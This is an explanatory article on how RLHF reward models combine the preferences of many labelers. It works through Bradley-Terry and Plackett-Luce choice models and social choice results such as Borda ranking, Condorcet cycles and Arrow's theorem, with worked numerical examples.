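# Combining Many People's Preferences into One Reward Model: Social Choice and the Plackett-Luce Model

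## How one reward model is trained on many people's judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots, on people's judgments of the models' output. People compare a language model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those comparisons by scoring each answer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give answers that score well. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe RLHF as the primary strategy that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google use to make their models more capable and controllable.

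The labelers who make the comparisons often disagree. The reward model still gives each answer a single score, so training has to settle their disagreements, even though nobody chose a rule for doing so. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has addressed similar problems since the eighteenth century.

### From comparisons to a policy

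*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline that later papers treat as standard. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to help turn GPT-3, which mostly continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. The contractors first wrote sample answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This fine-tuned model is the reference model, the starting point for the three steps of RLHF proper.

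In the first step, InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons. The full dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. To save money, the team had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each.

The next step is to train the reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). Training requires a formula that links rewards to choices, usually the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt therefore does not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula does not include the labeler's identity,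 so if one labeler prefers the first answer and another prefers the second, their choices are treated as conflicting measurements of the same quantity. This is called a pooled fit, because one reward model is fitted to everyone's data as if it came from one person.

The third step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The policy π should earn a high reward while staying near the reference model:

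$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they coincide. The number β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

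This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its scaled reward, with Z(x) as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Writing out the KL term and collecting the logarithms turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when π equals π\*. Developers cannot compute Z(x) in practice because it is a sum over every possible text, so they approach the solution with a reinforcement learning algorithm. Rafailov and colleagues fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but their method has the same optimal solution and assumes the same choice formula, so it pools labelers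 in the same way.

The exponential has a large effect. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the first has a reward 0.2 higher than the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the first answer about 55 percent of the time, which is close to an even split.

| β | Factor by which the odds shift, exp(0.2/β) | How often the trained policy gives the first answer |
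|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 98% |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the labelers' split. At β = 0.05 users almost never see the answer that 45 percent of the choices favored. The reference model does hold the policy back somewhat: if it gave the first answer only 1 percent of the time, training at β = 0.05 would raise that to about 36 percent and no further. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, draw the practical conclusion that errors of aggregation which look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy. (Their β multiplies the reward, so a large β in their notation is a small one here.)

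### Errors and differences in values

The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. How to interpret a reward model fit to their pooled judgments depends on why they disagreed the other 27 percent of the time.

Some disagreement among labelers is error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two data sets in which several labelers had judged each pair of answers. One prompt asks for an algorithm that finds a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, and one of the answers gives the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers instead. A labeler who prefers that answer because it sounds confident has made a mistake, since all the labelers share the standard that an answer should be correct.

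Another prompt in the same collection asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects all physical discipline, and the other lists some methods. Two labelers can understand both answers and still choose differently because they disagree about how people may treat animals.

When labelers disagree only because some of them make mistakes, there is a true reward, and combining their judgments is a statistical problem of estimating it. More data brings the estimate closer to the true reward, and a better method gets closer with less data. Condorcet's jury theorem, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, supports combining judgments when people judge a fact independently and are each right more often than chance. If every labeler picks the correct answer with probability 0.7, a majority of three is right with probability 0.78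 and a majority of eleven with probability 0.92, and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

For the pet question, however, more data only measures the split more exactly. Even if we knew that exactly 60 percent of all labelers would choose the rejection, we would still have to decide whether the majority should prevail or a minority with much more at stake should outweigh it. Any pair of scores for the two answers favors some people's preferences over others', and no fact about the answers makes one pair the correct estimate. Fitting the reward model therefore becomes a collective decision when labelers differ in their values, and only then. Conitzer and colleagues note that RLHF methods assume one ground-truth reward, which people's choices reflect with some noise. When the data come from people who differ, they write, the same method amounts to "a rather intransparent or flawed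 form of preference aggregation".

Zhang and colleagues found that labelers disagreed on about 39 percent of the pairs in one data set and 24 percent in the other, leaving aside cases where everyone was nearly indifferent. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per case. Errors in the answers played a part in 14 percent of cases in the first data set and 24 percent in the second, while differing tastes in length played a part in 38 and 44 percent. These shares are rough, because three of the researchers sorted the cases by hand and agreed with each other only moderately. Still, the finding that most disagreement in these data is something other than error looks solid. Much of it is also minor, such as a preference for a shorter answer about necklaces, and hardly a moral conflict. The reward models that the team trained predicted similar reward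 gaps for cases where labelers disagreed and cases where they agreed.

Some choices fit neither description. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that a labeler may have no preference and pick an answer only because the task requires one, as survey respondents have long been known to do. Two labelers may also read the instructions differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one and emotionally supportive to the other. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent labelers from a data set on harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Neither case calls for a voting rule, because labelers without preferences leave nothing to aggregate, and different readings of the instructions are better addressed by a clearer question.

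Developers rarely have the data needed to tell these cases apart. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation between labelers from random variation, and in principle repeated judgments by the same people would show which is which. A single label per comparison can't show this, and three labels are little better. With three labels per post in a data set of hateful and offensive posts, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) could not distinguish a real difference in threshold from one person misreading the post. Data sets that keep each labeler's own labels are also scarce, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports after searching for them.

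### Three people and three answers

Social choice theory has its own vocabulary, and a small case is enough to introduce it. Someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job and write a novel. Answer A encourages the plan, answer B weighs both sides, and answer C advises against it. Three labelers rank the answers:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | A | B | C |
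| Cara | B | C | A |

The whole table is a preference profile, which contains one ranking for each person. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns a profile into one ranking, score or choice for the group.

The simplest part of such rules is the majority comparison, which determines which of two answers more people prefer. Ann and Ben prefer A to both B and C, so A wins each comparison by two to one. An answer that beats every other answer in majority comparisons is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who proposed electing it.

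Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda wanted to count the size of each victory as well. An answer's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to another answer drawn at random. Two thirds of people prefer A to B and two thirds prefer A to C, so A scores 2/3. One third prefer B to A and everyone prefers B to C, so B also scores 2/3. C scores 1/6. A is the Condorcet winner, but it only ties with B on Borda's count because B beats C unanimously, while Cara puts A last.

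With more people, the two ideas can pick different winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. One candidate beats each of the other three in a majority comparison, though one of those wins is only 11 to 10. Another candidate has the highest Borda score because all 21 voters rank it above the weakest rival. Philosophers and economists still defend both ideas.

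A Condorcet winner need not exist either. If Ann ranks the answers A, B, C, while Ben ranks them B, C, A and Cara ranks them C, A, B, then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that arises even though each person's ranking is consistent. Rules that must produce a winner break such cycles in different places. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules produce three different winners from the same rankings. One option wins by Borda score, repeatedly eliminating the option with the fewest first places makes a second the winner, and discarding the narrowest majority in the cycle makes the third the winner.

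All these rules use only rankings. A social welfare function, in the sense that matters for reward models, combines several people's numerical rewards into one number for the group, for instance by adding them. (Kenneth Arrow, who founded the modern theory in the 1950s, used the same term for a rule that combines rankings into a group ranking.) With the rankings in the first table, Ann and Ben might each value A at 3, B at 2 and C at 1. If Cara values B at 4, C at 2 and A at 1, the sums are 7 for A and 8 for B, so B wins. If her preferences are weak, with 2.2 for B, 2.1 for C and 2.0 for A, the sums are 8 for A and 6.2 for B, so A wins. The rankings are the same in both cases, so adding rewards uses information that rankings don't contain. It also requires assuming that a unit of Cara's reward is worth the same as a unit of Ann's. Arrow thought such comparisons between people were meaningless.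 He proved that without them, no method of combining rankings over three or more options satisfies a short list of plausible conditions. Amartya Sen, among others, took the theorem as a reason to use information beyond rankings.

### How the two fields met

For several years RLHF and social choice theory had little to do with each other. Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, then applied it to summarizing text, where labelers have a fairly clear common task. InstructGPT extended it to almost anything a customer might ask, including controversial topics. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that aligning a model to the average labeler may be undesirable where labelers disagree, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group, but they had no theory of what to do instead.

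A few earlier papers had linked voting theory to the ethics of AI, but the work on language models dates from late 2023 to mid-2024. Abhilash Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF in 2023. That December, a workshop in Berkeley brought together voting theorists and people who trained language models, and it led to the position paper by Conitzer and colleagues. One of its co-authors, Nathan Lambert, had long worked on reward models and wrote in Interconnects' *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment* that he had had "no idea" that whole subfields of economics dealt with the problem. Other papers from the same months examined which classical conditions a learned reward satisfies. By June 2026, Halpern and colleagues had surveyed this work, beginning with the result that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit, under ideal conditions, ranks answers by their Borda scores.

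## The Plackett-Luce model: from rewards to choices

The Plackett-Luce model links rewards to choices from sets of two or more answers and to full rankings. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case with two answers. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a theory of choices from larger sets in 1959, and the statistician Robin Plackett applied the same idea to rankings in 1975.

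### Choices, rankings and pairs

Suppose Ann, one of the three labelers in the example about quitting a job to write a novel, values each answer a at r(a). When she picks a favorite from a set S of answers, the model gives a the probability

$$P(a \mid S) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(a)}}{\sum_{b \in S} e^{r(b)}}$$

Suppose Ann's rewards are 2 for answer A, which encourages the plan, 1 for the balanced answer B, and 0 for the discouraging answer C. The exponentials of these rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Ann therefore picks A 66.5 percent of the time, B 24.5 percent and C 9.0 percent.

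To get a ranking, the model has her choose repeatedly. She picks a favorite, sets it aside, picks a favorite from the rest, and so on. The probability of a full ranking is the product of these choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) \;=\; \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}}$$

After picking A, Ann picks B over C with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73.1 percent. She therefore reports the ranking A, B, C, which matches the order of her rewards, with probability 0.665 × 0.731, or 48.6 percent.

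| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48.6% |
| B, A, C | 21.6% |
| A, C, B | 17.9% |
| C, A, B | 6.6% |
| B, C, A | 2.9% |
| C, B, A | 2.4% |

With only two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \succ b) \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}} \;=\; \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Ann's reward for A is 2 higher than her reward for C, so she prefers A to C 88.1 percent of the time. The probabilities of the three rankings in the table that place A above C also add up to 88.1 percent, so including B doesn't change how often she prefers A to C.

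The probability of a ranking depends on Ann working from the top down. If she eliminated the worst answer first, using the same rewards with their signs reversed, she would give the ranking A, C, B 21.6 percent of the time instead of 17.9 percent.

### Two ways to derive the model

Luce started from an assumption about choice and did not mention rewards at all. His choice axiom, also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing a and b to be the same in every set that contains both. (Arrow's theorem has a condition with the same name, but that one concerns group rankings.)

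Suppose every answer has some chance of being Ann's choice. Pick any answer c as a reference, and let v(a) be the odds that she picks a over c when she sees only those two. The axiom implies that P(a | S) = v(a) P(c | S) in any set S that contains c. Since the probabilities add up to one, P(a | S) is v(a) divided by the sum of all the v's in S. The formula also holds when S does not contain c, because adding c would not change the ratios between the other answers' probabilities. Writing v(a) as the exponential of a reward r(a) gives the Plackett-Luce model, in which c has a reward of 0.

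For choices between two options, the axiom implies that the odds for A over C equal the odds for A over B multiplied by the odds for B over C. Ann's odds are 2.72 to 1 for both A over B and B over C, so her odds for A over C must be 7.39 to 1.

The other derivation starts from rewards and adds noise. When Ann chooses, her value for answer a is U(a) = r(a) + ε(a), and she picks the answer with the highest value. Economists call this a random utility model. If the noise terms ε(a) are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, where a draw falls below z with probability exp(−e^(−z)), this model also gives Plackett-Luce.

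A change of variable shows why. Let T(a) = exp(−U(a)), so the highest value gives the smallest T. The probability that T(a) exceeds t is exp(−t e^(r(a))), which is the distribution of the waiting time for a radioactive atom with decay rate e^(r(a)). If several atoms decay independently, the probability that a particular one decays first is its rate divided by the total rate, which is the choice formula. After each decay, the remaining atoms' further waiting times have the same distributions as at the start, so the order of decay follows the ranking formula.

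Other noise distributions give other models. Louis Thurstone used normally distributed noise in 1927, which leads to the probit model. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that Plackett-Luce is the only random utility model that satisfies Luce's axiom.

The noise may come from Ann's own wavering or from lasting differences between people, and the formula is the same either way. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) takes the second view in an example about recipes, where each recipe has a base desirability and each person's tastes add something to it. A 73 percent share for B over C can come from one person who wavers or from a crowd in which 73 percent always choose B. The fitted numbers measure how much anyone values an answer only in the case of the single person.

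### The likelihood, and splitting rankings into pairs

For a data set of pairs, in which a labeler preferred y⁺ to y⁻ for prompt x, training maximizes the log-likelihood

$$\ell_{\text{pairs}}(r) \;=\; \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

If Ann picks A over C, which the model gives a probability of 88.1 percent, the comparison contributes −0.13. If she picks C, it contributes −2.13. Each comparison moves the reward gap toward the chosen answer in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of that choice, which is 0.12 for A and 0.88 for C, so training adjusts the rewards most where they predict badly.

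For rankings of K answers, the log-likelihood adds up the successive choices:

$$\ell_{\text{rankings}}(r) \;=\; \sum_{\text{rankings}} \;\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \Big[\, r(x,y_k) - \log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)} \Big]$$

If a labeler names only a favorite, just the k = 1 term remains. With K = 2, the formula reduces to the one for pairwise comparisons.

Developers often convert rankings into pairs, as Halpern and colleagues note, and use the simpler formula. A ranking of nine answers consists of 8 successive choices but splits into 36 pairs, which the pairwise likelihood treats as independent observations. They aren't independent, because three independent comparisons with Ann's rewards would form a cycle 12.7 percent of the time, and a single ranking can't contain a cycle. If the Plackett-Luce model describes Ann, enough pairs still lead to the right rewards, since each pair has the same probability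 inside a ranking as it has alone, but the fit overstates how much evidence supports those rewards.

A more serious loss occurs when people differ. Suppose half of one group ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while half of a second group ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both groups, so the pooled pairwise choices cannot distinguish them, even though half of the second group ranks B first and nobody in the first group does. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general theorem that pairwise choices by differing labelers cannot identify how preferences are distributed among them, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

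### What one person's choices identify

In the earlier example Ann's rewards were 3, 2 and 1, and here they are 2, 1 and 0. The model gives the same probabilities for both, because a constant added to every reward cancels in larger sets just as it does in pairs. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues point out that the added amount can be random, as long as it is the same for every answer within a given choice. Ann's choices therefore can't show whether she likes or dislikes all three answers.

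Anyone who reports rewards has to choose a zero point by convention. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studies a French website where visitors vote between the answers of two language models. It shifts the models' scores to average 1000, which doesn't change any predictions.

The unit of reward is also a convention. Suppose Ann's rewards were 4, 2 and 0 and her noise were twice as large. Every comparison between U(a) and U(b) would come out the same, so her choices would not change. Only the ratio of reward to noise affects choices, and the Plackett-Luce model fixes the unit by assuming standard Gumbel noise. In that unit, a gap of 1 means odds of 2.72 to 1. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reports scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. On that scale, Ann's gap of 1 is about 174 points.

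Because the model measures rewards in units of noise, the fitted reward gap between two answers depends on how consistently a person chooses between them. If Ann prefers A to B nine times out of ten, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. If she prefers A every time, a larger gap always fits better, so no finite gap is best. We can't tell from her choices alone whether she cares a great deal about the difference or has a slight but steady preference and reads carefully.

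Her choices still determine the relative sizes of her reward gaps, so we know that A is as far above B as B is above C. But these relative sizes depend on the noise distribution we assume. Suppose someone prefers one answer to a rival 73.1 percent of the time and another answer to the same rival 99 percent of the time. The second reward gap is 4.6 times the first with Gumbel noise, but 3.8 times with normal noise. Even after we assume a distribution, one person's choices don't fix the zero or the unit of their rewards, which becomes a problem for welfare when someone wants to add Ann's rewards to Ben's.

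### Duplicate answers

Luce's axiom gives strange results when two answers are nearly the same. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the possible guesses at a person's favorite pet are "dog", "cat" and "feline", all with equal rewards. If the person sees only "dog" and "cat", the model gives each a probability of one half. If "feline" is added, each answer has a probability of one third, so the total for cat answers rises from one half to two thirds, even though "feline" means the same as "cat". With n ways of writing "cat", the total would be n/(n+1).

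The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. Later authors retold it with a red bus and a blue bus. If half of all people prefer dogs, "dog" should keep its half and the two cat answers should share the other half.

In random utility terms, the error comes from assuming that the noise is independent. "Feline" gets its own draw, so cats have two chances to come out on top, and the better of two draws is on average 0.69 higher than a single one. But whatever makes Ann favor cats on a given day raises the utility of both words together. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, apply the model to chatbots that offer a user several answers at once. The chance that the user's favorite comes from a given batch is proportional to the sum of the exponentials of its answers' rewards.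 Under that formula, a batch of two identical answers beats one equally good answer two thirds of the time, even though the user gains nothing from the second copy.

This can make a reward model favor the answers that labelers prefer less often. Xu and colleagues collected answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, using GPT-3.5 for short answers and GPT-4 for more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the labelers, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30 percent of the time and an informative one 70 percent of the time. The trained reward model picked the preferred answer for about 70 percent of test pairs when each query contained one answer of each kind. With one short answer and three informative ones per query, it scored the short answers higher and did worse than random guessing.

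The simulated labelers still chose an informative answer about 70 percent of the time, but they now split those choices among three informative answers, at about 23 percent each. The short answer got 30 percent, so its best-fitting reward is about 0.25 higher than that of each of the others. The experiment used a single prompt and no human labelers, but the same would happen with any labelers who split their choices among near-copies this way.

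With two different answers per query there are no copies to split the choices, so standard RLHF avoids this particular failure. Near-duplicates are nonetheless common in its data, because a language model tends to produce many wordings of a few substantive answers. (*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) designs reward learning that resists them.)

### How well the model fits human choices

The Bradley-Terry model is restrictive even for pairs. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but 9 reward gaps determine the probabilities for all of them. The model rules out majority cycles. It also requires that if majorities choose A over B and B over C, the majority choosing A over C is at least as large as the larger of those two. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 paper on training reward models, says that human preferences are often intransitive and uses Bradley-Terry as a "smooth surrogate" for them.

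*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test on human choices. It uses 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. A Bradley-Terry fit to these votes gives each model one score, averaged over all prompts. If the fit is right, the odds between two models should be predictable from their results against other models.

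For unrelated models they do. A line relating the logarithm of the actual odds to that of the implied odds has a slope of 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect match. Votes between related models are more lopsided than predicted. Llama 3 70B wins 64.7 percent of its votes against its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B, leaving out ties, while their results against the same other models imply 60.3 percent. Bakshi and colleagues also estimated a multiplier on the score gap for each kind of pair, relative to unrelated models:

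| Pair of models | Slope, votes of 2023–24 | Multiplier, 2023–24 | Multiplier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Same lab, different generation | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| Same generation, different size | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Versions of one model | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.24 |

The pattern in the older votes held despite changes in the mix of prompts and the timing of votes. The figure for versions is the least reliable, since it rests on 17 pairs and drops to 1.21 in a model that keeps all ties. The 2025 data are much smaller, and the interval for each kind of pair reaches or nearly reaches 1, but the 2025 data as a whole also reject the plain model.

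Correcting the misfit leaves the order of models on a leaderboard almost unchanged, because about 89 percent of votes are between unrelated models. RLHF, however, uses the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order, and it often compares two answers from the same language model. It is unclear whether the misfit also occurs there. In human comparisons of text summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs of summaries from the same model, but they did not find this when they used only the training portion of the data.

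### What correlated noise changes

Similarity can make votes more decisive because near-copies share most of what makes a person like or dislike them. The shared part cancels when people compare the two, which leaves less noise and makes a small difference in quality easier to see. A probit model can represent this by letting the noise in two answers have a correlation ρ:

$$P(a \succ b) \;=\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\sigma_\varepsilon\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

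Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ_ε is the standard deviation of the noise. As ρ rises, the denominator shrinks and choices become more consistent. If unrelated models have uncorrelated noise, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. The same correlation also reduces the duplicate problem. If two copies have identical noise, the cat answers' combined share stays at one half. Replacing Gumbel noise with independent normal noise would not help.

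A competing explanation is that labelers pay limited attention. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the reward gap by how much attention the labeler pays, and finds that one reward per answer remains accurate to within about ten percent. But Bakshi and colleagues point out that limited attention should make votes between hard-to-distinguish answers less decisive, while votes between near-copies are actually more decisive. Near-copies do produce more ties, at 44 percent for versions of the same model against 35 percent for unrelated models, so attention may still be part of the explanation.

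Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that pairwise choices alone can never determine the correlations, but choices of the best of three can. If all answers have equal average rewards, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are. On real ratings and rankings of sushi, jokes and films, their correlated model predicted choices only slightly better than plain Plackett-Luce, if at all. For people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi, median accuracy rose from 66 to 68 percent, and for jokes it stayed at 61. When they fitted the correlated model to pairs alone, it usually did worse than the plain one. The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu of two kinds of sushi. Plain Plackett-Luce selected two kinds of tuna, while the correlated model selected tuna and sea urchin, because many people who don't care for tuna like sea urchin.

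It is less clear whether any individual violates Luce's axiom, because Arena's public data do not identify voters and a crowd can violate the axiom even if each member obeys it. Suppose some voters like long answers and others like short ones. Their tastes for length don't affect votes between two versions of a model that writes long answers, but they move the result closer to an even split when either version competes with a model that writes short ones. Votes between the two versions then look unusually decisive. Bakshi and colleagues say they cannot distinguish this explanation from correlated noise within each voter.

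The PRISM data set comes closer to testing individuals, because 1,396 known people rated two to four answers on one screen. Their ratings of related models tended to rise and fall together. But Bakshi and colleagues found a clear duplicate effect in the participants' choices for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

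## The voting rule hidden in a pooled fit

A crowd's pooled rankings can violate the Plackett-Luce model even when every member follows it exactly. No single set of rewards is then correct, so the pooled fit produces a compromise. Under ideal conditions, that compromise ranks answers by their Borda scores.

### Individuals who fit the model and a crowd that doesn't

Suppose three equally large groups give the answers a, b and c the rewards below, and everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model.

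| | Rewards for a, b, c | Choose a over b | Choose b over c | Choose c over a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 1.8% |
| Group 2 | 0, 4, 2 | 1.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Group 3 | 2, 0, 4 | 88.1% | 1.8% | 88.1% |
| Everyone | | 59.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

In the whole crowd, majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. No scores can reproduce these majorities, because they would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). The best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. It would do the same for a crowd with no preference among the answers.

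The crowd also breaks Luce's axiom. When people choose among all three answers, each answer gets a third of the choices, so the odds between a and b are even. When they see only a and b, the odds are 1.46 to 1.

A single Bradley-Terry model can fail to fit a mixture of people even when their combined preferences contain no cycle. Suppose half of a crowd has rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and c, and the other half is indifferent. Then 61.6 percent choose a over b, and 61.6 percent choose b over c. Under a Bradley-Terry model with those two rates, 71.9 percent would choose a over c, but only 69.0 percent of the crowd does.

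Cycles need not be rare either. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite a result for randomly generated preferences: with just three labelers, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the answers approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) attributes this to a growing pool of labelers, but the number of answers is what matters. With three answers and all rankings equally likely, the probability levels off at about 9 percent however many people vote. (Some newer methods train on the cycle itself instead of forcing it into scores.)

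### Why the fit ranks answers by Borda score

Assume that developers have unlimited data for one prompt and that the reward model can give each answer any score. They draw the two answers for each comparison independently from a distribution D. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of all choices between y and z that favor y. The average log-likelihood per comparison is then

$$\ell(r) \;=\; \sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

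For one pair, let d be the reward gap r(y) − r(z). The pair contributes P log σ(d) + (1 − P) log σ(−d), weighted by how often it comes up. The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), so the slope of this contribution is P(1 − σ(d)) − (1 − P)σ(d). This simplifies to P − σ(d), the actual share of choices minus the predicted share.

At the best fit, raising or lowering r(y) a little can't improve the likelihood, so these differences must cancel across all of y's rivals:

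$$\sum_{z} D(z)\,P(y \succ z) \;=\; \sum_{z} D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

The left side is the Borda score of y, with its rivals drawn from D. (Drawing y itself counts as a tie.) The right side is f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum over z of D(z) σ(t − r(z)). The function f is the same for every answer, and it increases with t because σ does. An answer with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward, which proves the theorem.

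People's choices enter the equations only through the Borda scores, so two populations with the same Borda scores get the same reward model, even if their majority preferences differ. This is why the cyclic crowd and the indifferent crowd get the same rewards.

The proof assumes that a best fit with finite rewards exists. One does if, however we split the answers into two groups, some answer in each group sometimes beats an answer in the other. Otherwise, developers can add a small penalty on large rewards. If the data include every pair equally often, the penalty only adds another increasing term to the right side, so the order stays the same.

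The result dates from 1928. Ernst Zermelo's paper of that year, translated as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), begins with chess tournaments in which all players meet equally often and are ranked by number of wins. Zermelo mainly wanted to rate players in tournaments without that balance, but he also proved that in a balanced tournament the fitted strengths rank players by total score, as Glickman explains in *Introductory note to 1928*. Lester Ford proved it again in 1957, apparently without knowing Zermelo's paper. In 1963 Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed that no other model based on differences in strength always has this property, so a fit with Thurstone's normal noise can depart from the Borda order.

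Halpern and colleagues report that Zermelo and Ford assumed the results came from a Bradley-Terry model. They credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the version closest to the theorem above. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell brought the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity, instructions or passing mood. Their theorem covers all of these, so a pooled fit averages over moods by the same rule as over people.

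Real reward models meet the assumptions only roughly. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the theorem requires unrestricted reward functions, and that restricted ones can violate even guarantees that Borda's rule provides. Also, if developers choose some pairs more often than independent draws would produce, answers are compared with different mixes of other answers and no longer share the same f.

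### A majority winner that comes second

Return to the question about quitting a job to write a novel, with its encouraging answer A, balanced answer B and discouraging answer C. Suppose 55 percent of labelers rank the answers A, B, C, and 45 percent rank them B, C, A. A wins every majority contest with 55 percent, so it is the Condorcet winner. B loses to A but beats C unanimously. If all pairs come up equally often, the Borda scores are:

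- A: (0.55 + 0.55)/2 = 0.55
- B: (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725
- C: (0.45 + 0)/2 = 0.225

Solving the equations for the best fit gives B a reward 0.53 higher than A's, and A a reward 0.99 higher than C's. The fitted model gets every pair wrong:

| Pair | Actual share | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The errors cancel for each answer, as the theorem requires. For A, the prediction is 18 points too low against B and 18 points too high against C. Policy training then magnifies B's lead over A. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often and β is 0.2, the trained policy gives B about 93 percent of the time and A about 7 percent, even though most labelers rank A first.

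This outcome depends on how often C is sampled, although nobody ranks C first. If A and B are equally common among the sampled answers, B scores higher than A only while C makes up more than a tenth of the sample. Below a tenth, A scores higher, even though nobody's preferences have changed. This violates Arrow's independence condition, under which the group's ranking of A and B may depend only on how people rank those two.

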